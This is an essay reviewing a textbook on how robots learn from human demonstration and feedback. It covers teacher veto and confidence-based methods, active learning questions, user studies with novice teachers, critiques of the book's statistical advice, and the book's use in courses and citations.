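A teacher's silence is also ambiguous. TAMER ignores it, because the trainer may have looked away or left. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) collected critiques of a Pac-Man program from 26 people, and tested different instructions to the teachers and ways of interpreting silence. The program learned better from these people than from an automatic critic that judged every move against one known winning strategy. The researchers suggest this is because people don't discourage other ways of winning. This tolerance would be useful in a household, where there are probably several acceptable ways to load a dishwasher.

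### Stopping a mistake before it happens

With a reward button, the teacher can respond only after the robot has acted, which is too late to stop it from putting a spoon in the oven. In *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017) tested a method that lets the teacher veto an action beforehand. The robot looks at the object it intends to use next and waits two seconds. If the teacher does nothing, the robot goes ahead and records a reward of 0.25. If the teacher clicks on something else, the robot does that instead and records a reward of 0.5.

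The researchers rebuilt Sophie's kitchen and had 40 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, teach with both this method and interactive reinforcement learning, Thomaz and Breazeal's combination of rewards and guidance. Each person had three sessions with each method, and half started with each. In the first session, the median teaching time was 9 minutes with the veto and 16 without it. People also rated their effort lower with the veto, and their robots reached fewer dead ends. Thirty-eight of the 40 preferred the veto, and half of all participants gave control as a reason for their preference. Ten found reward and guidance more natural, some of them because it seemed more like real learning.

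Only 12.5% of the participants taught the whole recipe with rewards and guidance, whereas 17 of 18 had done so with rewards alone in the MIT study. Senft and colleagues attribute much of this difference to their participants, who knew less about machine learning than the original players and often forgot to reward correct actions. Their software also differed from the original, whose code was unavailable. It didn't pass reward back from a success to the actions that led to it, so forgetting to reward one step did more harm than it would have in a standard algorithm.

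The task also suited the veto. The kitchen always responded in the same way, so a robot that repeated the teacher's clicks would have baked the cake. Senft and colleagues acknowledge this objection but reply that learning at least removes loops from the demonstration. I don't think their study proves that rewards don't work, and they cite earlier work by Kaochar and colleagues, who found feedback poor for teaching a task from scratch but better for fine-tuning. A family might do best to demonstrate first and use the button later.

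### Corrections and confidence

In Chernova and Veloso's *Confidence-Based Autonomy*, the robot stops only when it is unsure, so the teacher doesn't have to approve every move. In a new situation, it checks how similar the state is to the demonstrations it has seen and how confident it is in its choice of action. If both are high enough, it acts. Otherwise it stops and asks the teacher to choose the action, which becomes a new example.

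Questions are not enough by themselves, because the robot asks about situations it finds unfamiliar, and it can be confident and wrong. The knife with the red handle, for example, looks to the robot much like the ten other knives it has correctly loaded, so it doesn't ask. Chernova and Veloso therefore also let the teacher supply the correct action when the robot has chosen wrongly, which deals with mistakes that only the teacher can recognise.

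In *Dogged Learning*, a method by Grollman and Jenkins, the robot indicates how certain it is about each part of a task, and the teacher decides whether to demonstrate more.

Most methods for correcting robots worked with distinct actions that last a while, such as picking up a plate, because the teacher needs time to notice a mistake and respond. Continuous movements are harder to correct. For robot navigation, Argall, Browning and Veloso developed one method in which the teacher marks performance as good or bad and another in which the teacher gives corrective advice. They also combined different kinds of feedback, weighting each by how well it had worked.

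### What a robot can ask

A teacher who chooses all the examples tends to repeat what the robot already knows. In *active learning*, the learner chooses what to ask, so that each answer is worth more. Cakmak distinguished three kinds of question for a robot. Suppose someone has taught it to pour from a jug into a cup:

- **Label query.** The robot carries out a whole pour of its own and asks whether it did it correctly. If the answer is yes, it has another demonstration. If the answer is no, it doesn't know which part was wrong.
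- **Demonstration query.** The robot moves its hand to a starting position it hasn't learned to pour from, and asks the teacher to show it what to do from there. The answer contains a whole movement, but the robot has less control over what it learns.
- **Feature query.** The robot stops partway through the pour, tilts the jug back and forth around one axis, and asks whether this matters.

Feature queries came from document classification, where asking someone whether the word "invoice" matters is quicker than having them sort hundreds of letters. This works because people understand words, but they are less likely to understand "does rotation about the x-axis matter?" Cakmak therefore had the robot show the rotation instead of naming it.

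This could help with the mixture models described earlier. Suppose a right-handed teacher demonstrates five pours, always with the jug's handle turned the same way. Because the handle's angle hardly varies across the recordings, the software will treat it as important. A sixth demonstration would probably repeat the habit. But if the robot turns the handle and the teacher says the angle doesn't matter, the software can allow more variation in it after that single answer.

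Some evidence suggests that people like being asked questions. Chernova and Thomaz report that Chao and colleagues compared a robot that asked questions with one that learned passively. The robot that asked questions learned better, and people thought it was more intelligent. Rosenthal and colleagues studied how adding information to a question can make people's answers more accurate.

Deciding when the robot should ask remains the harder problem. Standard active learning tries to keep the number of questions low but treats them all as equally burdensome. A question is more disruptive while the owner is draining hot pasta than after dinner. A cautious robot would also ask most at the start, when nearly everything is unfamiliar and the teacher may already have a plan for what to show it. Senft and colleagues, citing Cakmak and Thomaz, warn that people can become frustrated or confused when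 the robot controls the exchange.

Chernova and Thomaz describe a range from robots that depend completely on instruction to robots that explore with little help. Most systems they reviewed were near one end and stayed there throughout the task. Chernova and Thomaz wanted robots that could move along this range as they learned.

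## Testing with people who did not build the robot, and the book's use since 2014

Developers of LfD methods have often tested them by teaching the robot themselves, so the tests give little evidence of how well a family could teach it. Chapter 7 of the book explains how to test with other people. Chernova had seen why this matters in a 2012 study with two colleagues. One of them, Suay, describes the study in detail in a thesis (2016).

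### Three algorithms and 31 teachers

Nao, a small humanoid robot, sat at a table where battery-powered toy bugs crawled. It could pick up a bug from a marked spot with a magnet in its right hand, sweep a bug towards that spot with a brush in its left, or wait. The teacher had to train Nao to choose the right action based on the position of the bug nearest the spot. Thirty-one people taught this task with three algorithms, spending ten minutes on each.

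The three algorithms were interactive reinforcement learning, in which a person gives rewards and guidance; Confidence-Based Autonomy, in which the robot asks for help when it is unsure; and Behavior Networks, which builds a plan from kinesthetic teaching.

The researchers could teach the task with any of the three methods in ten minutes, and with Behavior Networks in under one minute. They knew the order of events mattered, so they placed the bugs by hand. Most participants let the bugs run, and a bug that wandered past at the wrong moment became a step in the plan. One person's robot had to detect a bug four times before it would pick one up. Nearly everyone taught the robot some false connection like this, and nobody taught the sweep successfully. Many erased the plan and started again, but the robot never showed them what it had recorded, so they couldn't see what had gone wrong.

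Participants taught picking up and sweeping most accurately with Confidence-Based Autonomy, though several corrected the robot after the bug had moved, so the software attached the correction to the wrong position. With interactive reinforcement learning, people largely matched the algorithm's assumptions by rewarding right actions and punishing wrong ones. But after ten minutes, when time ran out, even the best of these robots had learned the right action for only about 22% of positions. That was probably too little time for this method. In an earlier test, Suay needed an average of 14 minutes to teach Nao the easier version of a sorting task using this method.

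Chernova and Thomaz conclude that a policy a graduate student can teach in under a minute can become "impossibly complicated" with a novice teacher. This conclusion fits Behavior Networks well, but the other two methods less well. Not all the participants were novices, since six described themselves as expert roboticists.

The accuracy score is also flawed, because a robot that never moved would have scored 77.1%, the share of positions in which waiting was the right action. Participants seem to have judged their robots by how many bugs they caught. Satisfaction tended to fall as measured accuracy rose with Behavior Networks (a correlation of −0.35), but tended to rise with Confidence-Based Autonomy (0.39).

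Suay also misreads some of the correlations. For Confidence-Based Autonomy, the number of demonstrations had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, which he takes to mean that demonstrations account for 64% of the improvement. The share of variation in accuracy they account for is the square of the correlation, about 41%, and the correlation doesn't show that extra demonstrations caused the better results.

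The written comments are easier to interpret. People most often asked for more feedback about what the robot was sensing, a better idea of what it had understood, and a way to talk to it.

### How Sally and Bob would test their algorithm

Chernova and Thomaz explain study design through two fictional researchers, Sally and Bob, who have just finished their Amazing Task Learning (ATL) algorithm. Both can use it to teach a robot very successfully, and they want to know whether other people can too.

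They begin with hypotheses, each linking something they will change to something they will measure. One is that ATL will learn faster and from fewer examples than an older "baseline" algorithm. Another is that teachers will find kinesthetic teaching more satisfying than teleoperation.

Next, Sally and Bob choose a study design. In a *between-subjects* study, each person uses only one of the algorithms. In a *within-subjects* study, each person uses both, so differences between individuals matter less and the researchers need fewer people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation at the usual 5% significance level, a between-subjects study needs about 64 people in each group. A within-subjects study needs 34 people in total if each person's two scores correlate at 0.5. Chernova and Thomaz don't include a calculation like this or say how many people to recruit,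 which is a serious gap in a guide for beginners.

The drawback of a within-subjects study is that people improve with practice or get tired. Sally and Bob therefore use *counterbalancing*, in which half the participants start with ATL and half with the baseline. If using one algorithm would have too much effect on how people teach with the other, Sally and Bob should use a separate group for each algorithm.

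Counterbalancing gets harder with more conditions. Three algorithms can come in six orders, and Chernova and Thomaz recommend using every order equally often. Suay and colleagues used only three. Each algorithm came first, second and third about equally often, but Confidence-Based Autonomy came right after Behavior Networks whenever it wasn't first. Some people may have liked Confidence-Based Autonomy better because they had just spent ten minutes struggling with a plan they couldn't see.

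#### What to measure

Chernova and Thomaz warn against relying only on a questionnaire at the end, which many researchers assume is enough, because people avoid the ends of a rating scale and are reluctant to be rude about someone's robot. They recommend established questionnaires where possible, such as NASA-TLX, which covers topics including mental demand, effort and frustration. Sally and Bob should also have the robot log data such as the number of demonstrations, the time taken and the errors. If people say ATL is less frustrating, Sally and Bob may be able to find out why from the logs.

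The robot can't easily log some behavior, such as when the teacher laughs or looks it in the eye. Observers instead mark each occurrence on video, and the researchers check how well the observers agree. The percentage of agreement can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two observers each mark eye contact in 80 of 100 clips and agree on 90 clips. They would agree on about 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). *Cohen's kappa* divides their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

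#### Running the session

Sally and Bob read their instructions aloud from a script, so that everyone hears the same thing. Many participants will never have used a robot, so they first teach the robot a simple practice task that doesn't count. When someone asks for help, the researchers give a standard reply, such as telling the person to do what they think best. At the end, the researchers hold an informal interview, which may give them ideas for later work.

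Researchers' choice of participants limits what they can claim. If they recruit only robotics PhD students, their results apply only to those students. To test a household robot, they need people with little or no experience programming robots.

Researchers who test with novices also need approval from an ethics committee. Chernova and Thomaz think apprehension about this step is probably the main reason LfD researchers rarely run such tests. In their experience at three American universities, a typical study counts as minimal risk and often qualifies for a faster review. They refer readers to an example application and consent form in an appendix, but the table of contents lists no appendix and the online copy doesn't have one.

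### When an algorithm helps only novices

Suppose Sally and Bob test both algorithms with both novices and experts, a *2×2 design*. These accuracy figures are invented:

| | ATL | Baseline | Gain from ATL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 80% | 55% | +25 points |
| Experts | 85% | 90% | −5 points |
| Average | 82.5% | 72.5% | +10 points |

ATL is 10 points better on average, which is the *main effect* of the algorithm. Experts average 87.5% and novices 67.5%, so the main effect of expertise is 20 points. The *interaction* is the difference between the two gains, 25 − (−5) = 30 points.

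The average gain of 10 points is not representative of either group. If Sally and Bob had tested ATL only on themselves and their colleagues, they would have found it slightly worse than the baseline and might have dropped an algorithm that novices badly need.

They still have to test each of the three effects for significance, since a loss of five points among a few experts could easily be chance. They also can't make someone an expert by assigning them to a group. Everyone can use both algorithms, but the novices and experts are always different people, so part of the 20-point gap might come from something else, such as age.

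### Where the statistical advice falls short

Researchers usually decide whether a difference is real by calculating a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one. Chernova and Thomaz use the common threshold of .05. They rightly warn that a higher p-value doesn't show that two groups are the same, but some of their other advice needs correcting.

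Chernova and Thomaz write that researchers commonly report results with p below .1 as trends, and that these are usually interesting. This is risky in a study that measures many things, as they encourage Sally and Bob to do. Suppose the two algorithms are equally good and the researchers compare them on ten independent measures. The chance that at least one p-value falls below .05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. At .1 it is about 65%, so they would probably have a trend to report even though there was no real difference. Chapter 7 has no advice on correcting for multiple comparisons. A safer approach is to choose one or two main measures in advance, and to report the size of each difference with a confidence interval.

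Chernova and Thomaz suggest using regression to show that two groups are similar. But a regression that predicts accuracy only from a person's group gives the same p-value as an ordinary t-test, so it can't show similarity if the t-test couldn't. An *equivalence test* is designed to show similarity. Sally and Bob would decide beforehand how large a difference they could ignore, say 5 points. If the 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2 to 3 points, they could conclude that the algorithms were equivalent for their purposes. If it ran from −2 to 12, they still wouldn't know whether the algorithms were equivalent.

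Their table of statistical tests also omits the *Friedman test*, the standard choice when the same people rate three algorithms, as they did in Suay's study. For ratings from three or more groups, the table lists only the Kruskal-Wallis test, which assumes that each group consists of different people. The Friedman test ranks the ratings within each person, so someone who gives 4, 2 and 5 contributes the ranks 2, 1 and 3. It then checks whether the rank totals differ by more than chance would explain. A reader who followed the table could not correctly analyse the satisfaction ratings from Suay's study, which Chernova and Thomaz use to argue for testing with novices.

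### Courses, citations and other surveys

Most evidence that people use the book comes from university courses. *CS 7648 Interactive Robot Learning* (Gombolay, 2026), a graduate course at Georgia Tech in autumn 2026, requires it as one of two textbooks and assigns all eight chapters. The course changes their order, putting feedback and evaluation before skills and tasks. It also adds newer work, such as a 2023 paper read alongside the chapter on skills, and teaches preference learning and language entirely from other sources.

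To counter the fear of ethics committees, Gombolay gives students a point on their final grade if they apply for approval for their project, and a second point if they get it.

The website of Chernova's course on human-robot interaction hosts a copy of the book, but Chernova (2026), in *CS7633 Human-Robot Interaction Course Syllabus*, requires no textbook and assigns articles and conference papers instead. Georgia Tech (2026) lists the course for the same term as Gombolay's.

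Elsewhere the book is more often a reference than a textbook. Zhi Jane Li lists it as one of four reference books for a human-robot interaction course at Worcester Polytechnic Institute. Ahmadzadeh (2018) also lists it as a reference for *COMP5500*, a robot learning course at UMass Lowell. These are few examples, and Chernova has worked at two of the three universities whose courses list the book.

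Other courses don't use the book. University of Colorado Boulder's *CSCI 5322*, on algorithms for human-robot interaction, has no textbook and draws heavily on conference papers. The course *Human Robot Interaction* uses *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction* for its class on experimental design, so there is now an alternative to chapter 7 written for the same purpose.

The book's citation count is modest. In February 2024, Exaly's *sonia chernova publication by citations* listed 90 citations for the book, compared with 2,217 for a 2009 survey of LfD that Chernova wrote with Argall, Veloso and Browning, and 311 for a 2020 survey by Ravichandar, Chernova and others. The 2009 survey's five-year head start can't explain a gap of nearly 25 times, and the 2020 survey overtook the book within four years.

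Researchers who cite the book don't necessarily use its advice on testing. Suay cites it for its definition of learning from demonstration, and Hirschmanner cites it for the household scenario. Both draw on the introduction, but two works are too few to show a pattern.

The surveys also have different aims. Argall and colleagues classify methods by how the teacher demonstrates and how the robot derives a policy, so their survey is convenient for placing a new algorithm. *Learning From Humans*, a 2016 handbook chapter by Billard and colleagues, covers questions such as what and when to imitate, and gives particular attention to interfaces that convey force. A 2022 survey by Celemin and others focuses on interactive imitation learning, much of which falls within the scope of the book's chapter 6. Chernova and Thomaz cover a wider range of topics, with a chapter on how children learn and another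 on running a study, so they cover the algorithms more briefly.

### Real users and shared tests

In the book's last chapter, Chernova and Thomaz call for more tests with real users on real tasks, preferably in settings similar to those where the robot will eventually be used. Later studies have only partly met this request. Senft's participants taught a robot in a simulated kitchen, and Moorman's taught a real arm but never saw the results.

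Chernova and Thomaz also wanted researchers to be able to compare LfD methods. Most had been tried on only one task, often one nobody else used. In other parts of machine learning, researchers can run every method on the same data. This is harder when the robot asks its teacher questions, because fixed recordings can't provide the answers.

Researchers who want a fair comparison have to rebuild the rival methods and recruit people to teach with each. Suay describes the rebuilding alone as very time-consuming, because nobody had published reusable code. Chernova and Thomaz hoped that web-based studies and remotely operated robots would make such comparisons easier.

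Shared tests are easier to build for methods that learn from finished recordings. In 2019, Rana, Chernova and others published a skill-learning benchmark, which they used to examine the effects of the demonstrator's experience, the task's complexity and the robot's starting position. Simulated benchmarks such as RoboCasa365 now cover a wide range of household tasks. Researchers can use them to compare how well robots learn from the same demonstrations, but not how easily a newcomer can teach a robot.
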